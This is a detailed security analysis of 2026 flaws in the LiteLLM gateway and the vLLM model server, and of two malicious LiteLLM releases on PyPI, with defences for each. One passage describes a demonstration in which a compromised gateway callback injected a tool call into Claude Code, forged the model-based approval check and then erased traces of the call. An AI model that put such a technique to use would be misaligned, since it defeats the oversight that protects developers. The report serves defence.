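LiteLLM has had this problem before. Airia, whose gateway is built on LiteLLM, describes a 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-6825, in a setting for rules that run after each model call. The setting accepted the name of a function that runs operating-system commands.

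In CVE-2026-35029, a flaw in LiteLLM, the function that changes a running gateway's configuration did not check that the caller was an administrator. According to PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)*, an ordinary user could register a handler that pointed to their own Python code. Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that the gateway could load that code from cloud storage, so the attacker did not have to first place a file on the server.

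PointGuard AI lists versions before 1.83.0 as vulnerable, but Palmer, reporting research by the security company Check Point, gives 1.83.9 as the fixed release for this flaw and a related one. Version 1.83.9 is the safer one to use.

Hooks can also leak secrets by accident, because LiteLLM gives them more than the text they need to inspect. LiteLLM reported an incident in March 2026 in which custom guardrails returned all the request data they had received, including the original headers with callers' keys in plain text. LiteLLM logged the guardrails' output, so the keys appeared in spending logs and outside monitoring systems without any attack. A guardrail that removes phone numbers does not need the caller's key, so the gateway could have withheld it.

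### What an intruder can do with a hook

Obsidian Security demonstrated the consequences with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to a compromised LiteLLM gateway. The researchers used the chain of three flaws to run code on the server and register a callback (LiteLLM's term for plug-in code that runs during a request). The victim then opened Claude Code and typed "hello".

LiteLLM sent the request to the model as usual. When the response came back, the callback replaced it with a tool call that the researchers had written. Claude Code was in a mode where a model, instead of the developer, decides whether each tool call is safe. The request for that decision went through the same gateway, so the callback altered it too, and the agent ran the command. The researchers gained remote control of the developer's machine.

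Fu and colleagues had described this weakness in automatic review in their study of malicious routers. Obsidian Security's test adds a complete route to it from an ordinary user account, using a hook that LiteLLM provides. The test covered one agent in one mode, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. A developer who approved each command by hand would at least have had a chance to question why "hello" led to a command.

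Intruders can also wait on the gateway for new secrets. Microsoft (2026) lists the interception of newly configured provider credentials among the activities in a real LiteLLM compromise. If a company replaces its provider keys while the intruder's code is still running, it exposes the new keys too. It should first rebuild the gateway from a clean copy, then revoke the old keys and enter the new ones.

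An operator can look for signs of a takeover in the access log, such as ordinary users who create keys with very broad permissions or change their own role. Repeated requests with different master keys suggest that someone is guessing the key. Zenity Labs recommends an alert for any outside request to the guardrail tester, since legitimate users rarely need the tester and never need to reach it from the public internet.

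Operators also need to inspect the hooks. LiteLLM's administration pages show custom guardrails but not callbacks loaded from the configuration file, so Obsidian Security advises operators to read that file directly. It also advises them to verify that the installed LiteLLM code is intact, because an intruder who can run code may have changed the program as well as its settings.

Once an intruder controls the server, its logs are weak evidence because the intruder can edit or delete anything the gateway stores locally. The operator should therefore copy logs to a separate system as the gateway writes them. The model provider's records may also fail to show the attack. In the Claude Code demonstration, the callback removed traces of the false tool call before the next request went to the model. But the command still ran on the developer's machine, so that machine's process history and the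 agent's session record are better places to look.

### Whether to trust the administrator

LiteLLM's maintainers treat administrators as trusted. An administrator's job includes installing hooks and choosing where the gateway sends traffic, and software can't do much to protect a company from the person the company chose to run it. On this view, an administrator who runs code on the gateway has used a power they were given. LiteLLM's security policy also lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as leaving out the master key, as "explicitly not in scope".

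This explains why the ratings of CVE-2026-59821 differ so much. LiteLLM rates it 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker needs a highly privileged account. Red Hat, which supplies software to companies, agrees that such an account is needed but rates the flaw 7.2 because the attacker gains full control of the gateway process and every secret in it. The scores use different versions of the scoring system, so the gap is slightly smaller than it looks, but an operator would still respond very differently to a "low" rating than to an "important" one.

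A gateway accepts a key without verifying that the person holding it is the administrator, which is the obvious objection to the maintainers' view. On 294 of the gateways that Wiz scanned, anyone who had read the setup guide had the same powers as the administrator. According to GitLab's entry for CVE-2026-59821, callers could be treated as administrators on a gateway without a master key, so they could reach the flaw without an account. Obsidian Security's chain also counts against the maintainers' view, because it turned users whom nobody had chosen to trust into administrators.

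A company may make someone a gateway administrator to manage AI budgets without giving them any rights over its cloud account. But LiteLLM administrators can create a pass-through route, which forwards requests to any address. Wiz used one to reach the cloud metadata service and obtain the credentials of the machine that ran the gateway. Amazon's stricter version of that service did not prevent this. LiteLLM has not changed the feature, which has no CVE. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using the technique against a real gateway.

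The maintainers' position is a reasonable way to decide what counts as a bug, since every administrative program has to trust somebody. But it is a poor guide to how an organisation should set up its gateway, because operators will lose keys and forget settings. The maintainers seem to accept part of this. Since LiteLLM version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key no longer treats every caller as an administrator, even though the policy puts that mistake out of scope.

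Obsidian Security sensibly suggests treating any gateway administrator as someone with full access to its server. For many companies, this would mean having far fewer administrators.

### Separating administration from model traffic

The simplest change is to set a strong master key. This needs no upgrade and would have blocked every attack path in Wiz's study that depended on the default key. It doesn't help if someone steals the key or gains the administrator role another way, so operators also need to limit what an administrator's key can do from an ordinary network.

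Applications need a gateway's model functions but rarely its administrative ones. LiteLLM serves both at the same address. An operator can put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway, a server that receives each request first and forwards only permitted ones. The proxy can then accept administrative requests only from a separate, restricted network.

While there was no patch for CVE-2026-40217, X41 D-Sec suggested blocking the guardrail tester at the reverse proxy. This was useful advice, but blocking the tester alone left open the function that saves guardrails, which Obsidian Security found to be even less protected. A proxy that permitted only the model functions an organisation uses would have blocked both, even before anyone knew they were vulnerable.

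With such a proxy, someone on the internet with a default master key could still run up a bill for model calls, but could not install a guardrail or change the configuration. Obsidian Security's attack chain would have failed at the start for an outsider with a tenant's key, because creating and changing keys are also administrative functions. The drawback is that users who want a new key would have to connect to the restricted network or ask an administrator.

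Separation would not have stopped CVE-2026-42208, because every model request passes through the flawed key check. It would have stopped the MCP bypass only if the organisation kept MCP off the public address. It also does not protect against an intruder already on the administrators' network. Among the structural changes, it still probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because it requires no changes to LiteLLM and protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

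### Turning off code that arrives at run time

An organisation can also stop a running gateway from accepting new code. SentinelOne recommends switching off custom guardrails as a temporary measure for operators who can't upgrade, but many organisations could leave them off permanently. They would instead keep their hooks in a code repository, have a second person review each change, and build the hooks into the container image. If the gateway can't write to the hook files, a stolen administrator key is no longer enough to install a hook.

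Building hooks into the image makes them slower to change. If staff are pasting a secret project name into prompts, an administrator who can add hooks directly can have a guardrail working in minutes. A built-in hook needs a review and a new deployment, which might take hours. For urgent cases, a company could keep an adjustable list of blocked words, since a list of words can't run commands.

Switching off guardrails alone would leave other ways in. The gateway must also reject configuration changes that name new Python modules and requests to add MCP servers that it would start as local programs. LiteLLM lets only administrators register such servers and limits which commands they can use, but Obsidian Security could still run arbitrary commands this way in version 1.88.0. The company calls this a trade-off, not a bug, because the feature exists to start local programs. Organisations that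 don't use local MCP servers can turn the feature off without losing anything, and those that do can run the servers on a separate machine and have the gateway connect over the network.

None of this helps if an attacker gains code execution through some other flaw, because they could then load a hook into the running process without changing any file. If the files are read-only, restarting the gateway from a clean image would at least remove the hook.

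### Sandboxing the hooks

Organisations that need run-time hooks have to limit what those hooks can do. LiteLLM's word search was weak because it relied on recognising dangerous code. RestrictedPython is better because it controls which operations the code can perform. But the hook still runs inside the gateway's process, where the provider keys are held, so a single mistake in the restrictions exposes all the keys.

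A more secure design would run each hook in a separate process or container with no keys and no network access. The gateway would send the hook the text to inspect and receive a verdict. An attacker who escaped the Python restrictions would then reach only an almost empty container. The isolation would slow every request slightly, and a hook that must contact an outside service, such as a commercial content filter, would need a specific exception to the network restriction.

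X41 D-Sec and Zenity Labs also advise operators not to run LiteLLM as root. The official image runs as root by default, though LiteLLM offers another image that doesn't. Running without root makes it harder for an intruder to change the container or break out of it, but it does little to protect the provider keys, because the gateway must be able to read them whichever account it uses.

Even a perfect sandbox protects only the server. A guardrail that is allowed to change responses can add a tool call, which the agent will run on the developer's machine, outside the gateway's sandbox. The gateway should therefore limit what it accepts back from a hook. Many guardrails only need to allow or block a message, and those that remove personal data could be allowed to change ordinary text but not tool calls. A callback like Obsidian Security's could then not add or change tool calls unless the intruder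 controlled the gateway process itself.

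## Two malicious LiteLLM releases in 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI twice in 2026, on 24 March and 21 October. A company could lose its provider keys to either version even if its gateway had a strong master key and no outsider could reach it, because the company's own machines downloaded the malware.

In March, the attackers stole a publishing token and uploaded the packages themselves. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process to prevent this. In October, an attacker took control of the new process and used it to build, sign and publish the malware.

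### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March, a hacking group called TeamPCP used one of the project's automated accounts to release a malicious version of Trivy. According to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A developer who had chosen an older version could still receive the malicious code.

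LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test the code and publish each release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it ran the malicious version. All the steps shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries that distribute LiteLLM's container images. A scanner doesn't need these credentials, but the malicious Trivy could read them.

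The attackers used the stolen PyPI token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither version passed through LiteLLM's pipeline. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe, because that image doesn't use the PyPI packages.

According to Datadog Security Labs, TeamPCP had already attacked npm (the main index of JavaScript packages), Aqua Security's internal GitHub account and the security company Checkmarx before LiteLLM. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the group compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. It used stolen credentials to keep the campaign going, since a token from one victim's machine could let it publish malware under that victim's name.

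TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through an ordinary developer tool, and Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically target AI systems. Gateways were still unusually valuable to compromise because they hold so many keys. Australian police have since charged two men they accuse of belonging to the group.

### Why clean source code gave no protection

Anyone can read LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, but most people install the package from PyPI with a program called pip. An ordinary installation doesn't check that the package matches the source code. The attackers changed only the packages, so a company that reviewed every line on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. People who installed LiteLLM directly from the GitHub source were unaffected.

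The malicious LiteLLM releases in March had a genuine name, project page and publishing account, so checking the name would not have exposed them. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one, and a careful developer can avoid it by checking the name.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid the malware in the file that runs the gateway. It ran only when a program loaded that file, so someone who used LiteLLM just as a library to call models might never have triggered it.

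Version 1.82.8 was much more dangerous because it also contained a start-up file. Each time Python starts, it reads every file ending in ".pth" in site-packages, the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files mostly list other folders to search for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". This feature has legitimate uses, such as starting a tool that measures test coverage.

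A developer who installed 1.82.8 would have started the malware even by running a Python script that didn't use LiteLLM. Installing another package with pip would also have started it, because pip is a Python program.

The malware searched the machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It also took access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across clusters of machines, and tried to spread through those clusters. It encrypted the data it found and sent it to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

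### How a bug exposed the malware

The start-up file launched a second Python process to do the stealing. Python reads this file every time it starts, so the second process launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of resources. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* describes this as an accidental "fork bomb".

A machine at the AI company FutureSearch crashed this way. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48 UTC. One of its developers investigated with Claude, and Willison (2026) quotes their conversation. Claude downloaded 1.82.8 again inside an isolated container and confirmed that the copy on PyPI was malicious.

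The attackers then tried to disrupt the response. Bots flooded the GitHub discussion of the compromise with hundreds of comments, and someone used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned". People still sent 13 reports about the packages directly to PyPI.

The malware might have stayed on PyPI much longer without the bug. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the company's automated tools blocked both versions within seconds, which would have protected its customers. But PyPI did not receive its first report until 79 minutes after the upload.

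### How long the March packages were live

Published figures for how long the malicious releases were available range from 40 minutes to three hours. The best figure is 2 hours and 32 minutes, from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI imposed the quarantine that ended the downloads. Counted from the first upload, that figure puts the start of the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the exposure at three hours, which is much closer to the true length than two shorter estimates. Dholakia and Jaffer give about 40 minutes, which would mean that it ended at about 11:19, and FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* gives 46 minutes. Both are too short, since FutureSearch's own developer found the malware later than that and could still download it. Dholakia and Jaffer advise anyone who installed LiteLLM between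 10:39 and 16:00 to check their machines, and operators should use that wider window.

The 46-minute figure also led to an undercount of downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, repeats an estimate of 46,996 downloads, which covers only those supposed 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full exposure.

The malicious releases were downloaded about 780 times a minute, compared with a usual average of roughly 1,700 for all versions of LiteLLM. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations were accepting the newest version automatically. The estimate is rough because downloads vary with the time of day.

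The evidence supports only a download count, about 119,000, and the number of infected machines is still unknown. Automated downloads inflate the count, and some copies of 1.82.7 never ran. But a company that keeps its own package cache may download one copy and install it on many machines.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain could appear in the archive because one employee or supplier had an account on that domain, so the count doesn't mean that attackers broke into 2,488 companies. The archive does show that the malware collected a large amount of real data in a few hours.

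### A key published in May

LiteLLM stopped publishing new releases while it investigated, then introduced a new pipeline. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the pipeline ran security scans in isolated environments and handled releases in a separate repository. LiteLLM could no longer publish to PyPI with a permanent token. The company also signed its Docker images and prevented changes to numbered Docker releases after publication.

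The October attacker began outside this pipeline, with the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), someone accidentally put the master key for one of the platform's installations in a public GitHub repository on 27 May. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

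The key remained unsafe after the file was overwritten, because anyone could already have copied it. On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there.

The platform needed a token so that its agents could submit proposed changes. But LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token from the account of the person who owned the company's GitHub organisation, so the attacker now had an owner's control over every repository. GitHub had issued the token after the owner completed two-factor login, and did not ask for a second factor again when someone used it for sensitive changes.

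### Taking over the release pipeline

That evening, the attacker created temporary branches in two repositories and used them to run automated workflows that sent out any secrets the workflows could access. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) places this between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC. The attacker obtained two engineers' GitHub tokens and tokens for several internal systems, and deleted the records of both runs minutes later.

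On those other systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI models. Nobody has publicly identified this person or group, and no published account links them to TeamPCP.

On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a repository whose name differed from that of LiteLLM's real one by a single hyphen. The attacker couldn't get the change approved under the release repository's strict rules, so they used the owner's token to turn off the protection.

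The attacker then started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM's pipeline built version 1.107.0 from the attacker's code and published it on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. The Docker images followed at 11:46. A few minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of the release.

Markovic reported that LiteLLM initially believed the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs of an internal gateway, perhaps after exploiting a recently patched flaw. LiteLLM replaced this explanation on 23 October. However, during the investigation it found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response. A gateway that logs responses could therefore be storing such tokens, even though logged tokens played no part in this attack.

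### What version 1.107.0 did

The October malware also used Python's start-up files. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three added files in all seven builds of the package. One was a ".pth" file that loaded the credential stealer. Another was named "sitecustomize". Python also loads a file with this name automatically when it starts, which lets administrators apply settings to every program on a machine.

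Like the March version, the malware took cloud credentials and SSH keys. It also took browser passwords and login tokens for AI tools such as Claude and Codex. If it could reach a LiteLLM gateway's database, it copied the tables that hold the provider keys. LiteLLM encrypts those keys, but the malware also collected environment variables, where operators often keep the secret that decrypts them.

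The "sitecustomize" file installed a backdoor. Every hour, the backdoor ran the credential theft again, then downloaded and ran whatever code the attacker had supplied. Updating LiteLLM was therefore not enough to clean an infected machine. LiteLLM advised operators to delete the malicious files before using pip, because running pip would otherwise start the malware again. Operators then had to replace every secret the machine could reach. They couldn't narrow the list by inspecting network traffic, because the malware encrypted the data before sending it.

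Again, the public source code was clean. Singh compared the package with LiteLLM's repository and found that it didn't match its stated version. The GitHub tag for 1.107.0 pointed to code marked as 1.108.0, while the package was mostly a copy of later code. Routinely comparing packages with their source might catch such attacks, but the check would need tuning to avoid flagging legitimate releases. Singh found five edited files, and four of the edits also appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases.

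The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers. As in March, this figure includes automated downloads, so it is not a count of infected machines.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing the stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. This fits the pattern of LLMjacking. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

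### The two incidents compared

| | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Point of entry | Malicious Trivy scanner, which could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials | Master key published in May and never revoked |
| Did the official pipeline build the release? | No, the attackers uploaded it directly | Yes |
| Were Docker users affected? | Not with the official image, but possibly if they built their own | Yes, with the tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable |
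| Time to removal | PyPI: 2 h 32 min | PyPI: 1 h 43 min; GitHub's image registry: 2 h 4 min; Docker Hub: 2 h 33 min |

A Docker tag is a label that identifies which image to download. The tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" move to a new image with each release, so people who used them received the malware without choosing version 1.107.0. People who specified an older version were safe, as were paying LiteLLM customers who used its private registry.

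PyPI quarantined the October package sooner after its upload than the March one because someone noticed it sooner. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it publicly at 12:06, 26 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined it 77 minutes after that report, slightly longer than the 72 minutes it took after the first report in March.

LiteLLM learned of the October release shortly before 13:00, or 6 a.m. in California. The Docker images took longer to remove because the company had to wake the people with access to the registry. Giving more staff access would speed up removal, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal. A safer option might be an emergency account that can withdraw releases but not publish them.

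### Why signing and two-person approval did not stop October

After March, LiteLLM signed its Docker images so that customers could confirm where they came from. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signing key signed that exact image. Checking signatures would expose an image that an attacker had uploaded with stolen registry credentials. But in October, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious image, so customers who checked its signature would have found it valid.

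LiteLLM replaced the signing key on 23 October and moved to "keyless" signing on 15 November. With keyless signing, the pipeline receives a short-lived certificate for each release instead of using a stored key, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. This would not have stopped the October attack, because the certificate confirms which workflow signed the image, and the attacker was running the official workflow.

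A signed record of where the code came from would have been more useful. A customer's software could then have rejected any release not built from LiteLLM's real repository. An exact comparison would detect one extra hyphen in a name, which a person might miss. The record would have to come from a part of the system that the repository's owner couldn't alter, or the attacker could have falsified it.

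Two-person approval failed because the attacker had both people's tokens. Normally, an engineer started each LiteLLM release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office approved it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it.

The rule would probably not have been enough even if it had not been relaxed. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to weaken or remove it. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens instead because changing the rules would have left more obvious traces in the logs. The more basic weakness was that one token could switch off the controls meant to limit it. A rule is much stronger if an owner needs a second person, or the physical device, to change it.

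### Which defences would have stopped which attack

An organisation that installs LiteLLM could have avoided both attacks by pinning the version or by waiting a day before installing a new release. Most of LiteLLM's own options would have stopped only one attack.

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. A lock file records the version of every package in a project, along with a hash, or fingerprint, of each package file's contents. If a package file changes, its hash no longer matches and the installer rejects it. Pinning an earlier version would have been enough to avoid both malicious releases, because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones unchanged.

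Checking hashes protects users when an attacker changes what an existing label refers to, as TeamPCP did with the Trivy add-on. Docker users can get the same protection by specifying an image by its digest, a hash of its contents. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for recording a project's packages, saves the versions but not the hashes.

Pinning doesn't protect someone who updates while a malicious release is available. A developer who refreshed a lock file at noon UTC on 24 March would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and the installer would then have accepted the package on every machine that used the file.

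A waiting period covers this gap. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. It calls this a "dependency cooldown", which is unrelated to the cooldowns that gateways apply to failed deployments. Both malicious releases were gone from PyPI in under three hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. But the setting affects only Python packages and would not have stopped Docker from downloading the "latest" image.

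Waiting to install a new release works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. If every user had waited three days, no crash would have exposed the malware in version 1.82.8 on the first morning. Security companies would still scan new packages as they appear, as Upwind's October report suggests, but an attacker could write malware that stays inactive longer than the usual wait.

LiteLLM could have stopped the March attack by pinning Trivy to a version from before 19 March. It could also have kept its publishing credentials away from the scanner. Short-lived credentials would have helped too. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishing, a project registers its build workflow with PyPI, which gives the workflow a temporary token for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. Malicious code that ran during the publishing step could still misuse the temporary token, so that step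 must still be isolated.

Trusted Publishing was already in place in October but did not stop the attack, because PyPI trusted the workflow and the attacker had changed what the workflow built.

A narrowly scoped token would probably have stopped the October attack. The Agent Platform needed permission to propose changes, but not to turn off the release repository's protection. The attacker tried to change that repository through the normal approval process and failed.

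Even so, the limit might not have been enough by itself. An agent that proposes code changes may need permission to create branches, and the attacker used new branches to run the workflows that sent out the engineers' tokens. LiteLLM would also have had to keep those tokens out of reach of workflows on unreviewed branches. In March, a narrower token would have done little, because the attackers wanted to publish LiteLLM and the token existed for that purpose.

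Revoking the exposed master key in May would have blocked the route the October attacker used. Of the measures here, it takes the least effort, and LiteLLM had already decided to do it. Before closing an incident, someone should check that the exposed key no longer works, because a planned revocation is easy to overlook.

Replacing keys on a regular schedule is a weaker protection. A 90-day schedule would have retired the master key before October, but it would probably have made no difference in March, when attackers used the stolen credentials against LiteLLM at most five days after the malicious version of Trivy was released. Only immediately replacing every credential that Trivy could have read might have stopped that attack, and only if LiteLLM had known in time that it had run the malicious version.

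### Indirect installs

Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM. A framework for building agents, for example, might install it to communicate with models. Pinning the framework to an exact version doesn't pin the version of LiteLLM. If the framework accepts any recent LiteLLM release, a fresh installation during the attack would have included the malware.

The start-up file in version 1.82.8 made this much worse, since the malware ran even if the framework never loaded LiteLLM's gateway.

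FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM at the time of the March attack and found that 88% would have accepted a malicious version. Only 283 had a rule that excluded both malicious releases. Another 1,671 set no suitable limit on the version, and the remaining 383 presumably had limits too loose to exclude both.

These figures count packages, many of which may have very few users. But they leave out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package. FutureSearch notes that the true reach was therefore larger.

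The developers of these packages can't easily solve the problem for their users. A lock file protects a developer's own builds, but people who install the package don't receive the lock file. The developer could require one exact version of LiteLLM, but packages that required different versions could not run in the same environment. Users would also have to wait for each developer to approve every security fix. It makes more sense for the organisation that runs the final application to lock the complete set of packages, including those it didn't choose directly.

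An organisation can find hidden copies of LiteLLM by searching its machines and container images as well as its developers' package lists. The search should include build machines, which often install packages automatically and hold publishing credentials like those attackers stole from LiteLLM in March.

### Waiting or patching

Waiting to install new releases protects against malicious ones but delays security fixes. LiteLLM needed frequent security updates throughout 2026, and attackers exploited the flaw in its key check within 36 hours of disclosure. A fixed three-day wait could leave a gateway exposed when the risk of attack is highest.

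The conflict is limited because the wait starts when the release comes out, which may be some time before anyone announces the flaw. LiteLLM included the fix for the key check in a stable release before publishing the advisory. If at least three days pass between the two, an operator with a three-day wait can install the fix as soon as the advisory appears.

But attackers can also study a release before the advisory comes out. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can now turn a public patch into a working attack before users have upgraded. It therefore releases fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry first, so customers with access can inspect and install them while the flaws are still secret. Everyone else gets the fix and the advisory together and can't safely delay upgrading.

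For those users, the best compromise is probably to wait by default and make an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates, already do this. The exception applies only when an advisory names the repaired release, so an attacker can't trigger it just by publishing a new package.

Operators lose this protection if they respond to a warning by installing the newest version. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, reported on 14 October that LiteLLM users should patch immediately. A week later, the malicious release was the newest version on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes. Operators should instead install the exact version named in the advisory and check its hash against a trusted source.

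A short wait is less risky if the gateway accepts requests only from the company's network and keeps its administrative functions on a separate one, because fewer attackers can then reach a newly announced flaw. The operator can use the wait to run the new release on a machine with no real credentials and watch for unexpected connections. This test could reveal a package that sends data to an unfamiliar server as soon as Python runs, but it would miss malware that stays inactive at first.

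## Model downloads that run code in vLLM

An organisation that runs open models behind its gateway has to download them, and a model can come with its own Python code. The model server vLLM has a setting that is supposed to block this code. Advisories published between December 2025 and May 2026 describe three flaws that let the code run even when vLLM was set to block it.

An attacker can use any of them by publishing a model and waiting for someone to load it. The attacker's code then runs on the model server, where it can read every prompt the gateway sends there and change the responses.

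### What arrives with a model

An operator can start vLLM with the name of a model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The name, such as "example-lab/chat-7b", combines an account and a model. It identifies a repository, which is a folder of files that vLLM downloads. The largest files hold the weights. Others belong to the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens and back. A configuration file gives the model's architecture, including its family and the number and size of its layers.

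vLLM reads the configuration first to find out which code it needs. For a common architecture, that code is already part of vLLM or of Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models. The downloaded files then supply only numbers and settings.

New model designs often need code that neither program contains yet. The publisher can add this code to the repository as Python files, so that users don't each have to write it themselves. A configuration field called auto_map names the code to load for each part of the model, and it can also name code in a different repository. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

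The trust_remote_code setting controls whether vLLM runs code downloaded with a model. It is off by default, so a model that depends on its own code should fail to load. An operator who wants to use that model has to turn the setting on, which permits all the code in the repository, whether it computes attention in a new way or steals passwords.

Many developers misunderstand this switch. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about it and its equivalent on another platform, PyTorch Hub. They found that many users thought the switch only let the library load metadata. Others believed that choosing a particular version of a model turned it on.

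### Safe weights and an unsafe configuration

Weight files used to be the better-known danger. Many older ones use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Opening a malicious file can therefore run a command before the program loads any weights.

Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file has a short header that lists each array of numbers with its shape and position, followed by the numbers. The file contains no code to execute, so the program that reads it only copies the numbers into memory. Siddiq and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.6% of models use the format, but the estimate counts every model equally, including the many that hardly anyone downloads.

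Safetensors covers only the weights. The configuration file is plain text, but the loader acts on what it reads there. If the file names a Python module and the loader fetches and runs it, a repository with safetensors weights and no Python of its own could still make a server run a stranger's code from somewhere else.

### Three ways past the switch

CVE-2025-66448 affected the vLLM code that reads configurations for one model family, Nemotron Nano VL. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66448*, vLLM downloaded and ran the code referenced in a configuration's auto_map field as soon as it read the configuration, even if the caller had explicitly turned trust_remote_code off. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking model and keep the malicious code in a separate repository. Someone who checked the model's files would have found only a line of text naming that repository.

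Anyone with a Hugging Face account could set this up, but they still had to get an operator to load the model. The operator probably didn't have to be looking for a Nemotron model, because the configuration file specifies the model's family. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

CVE-2026-22807, published in January 2026, was broader. Before vLLM loads a model, it looks up the code for the model's architecture in a registry. Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* explains that, at this stage, vLLM ran the code named in every auto_map entry without checking the switch, regardless of the model's family.

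The code ran while the server was starting, before it accepted any requests, so no API key or gateway could have prevented it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) notes that the attacker needed influence over the model's repository or over a local folder that vLLM loaded it from. The attacker could therefore be the model's publisher, someone who has taken over the publisher's account, or a colleague who can write to the company's shared model folder. The flaw affected versions 0.10.1 and later until 0.14.0 fixed it.

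CVE-2026-4944 was in the source files that vLLM keeps for each model family. The files for Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5 each load an extra component, a vision model in one case and an image processor in the other. Both files kept the switch permanently on, perhaps because those components needed custom code to work. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), this overrode the operator's own setting. The attacker again needed an operator to load a malicious model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

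NVD's entry for CVE-2026-4944 mentions only version 0.14.1 and lists no fixed release. But the flaw seems to have a second CVE number. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes the same error in the same two files under CVE-2026-27893, which became public two months earlier, in March. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* lists versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0 as affected, and 0.18.0 as the fix. An operator who finds CVE-2026-4944 in a scan should therefore install at least 0.18.0.

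### Why each repair left another path open

The three flaws were in different parts of vLLM, and each fix changed only the reported part. The fix for CVE-2025-66448 corrected the code that loads configurations. But the model registry, in another file, used the same Transformers function to fetch and run outside code, and it had no check until version 0.14.0.

The hard-coded settings were harder to find. A developer who searched vLLM for calls that ignored the switch would have missed these two, because both calls did set trust_remote_code, but to the wrong value. According to OSV, the code already included both earlier fixes, but they did not remove the new flaw because it was on different code paths.

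vLLM had to apply the operator's choice correctly everywhere it might load code, and one omission was enough to undo it. LiteLLM's forbidden-field checks failed in much the same way. A sturdier design would load all outside code through a single function that looks up the operator's setting itself, so that no other part of the program could omit or override it. An automated test could then reject any new code that bypassed that function.

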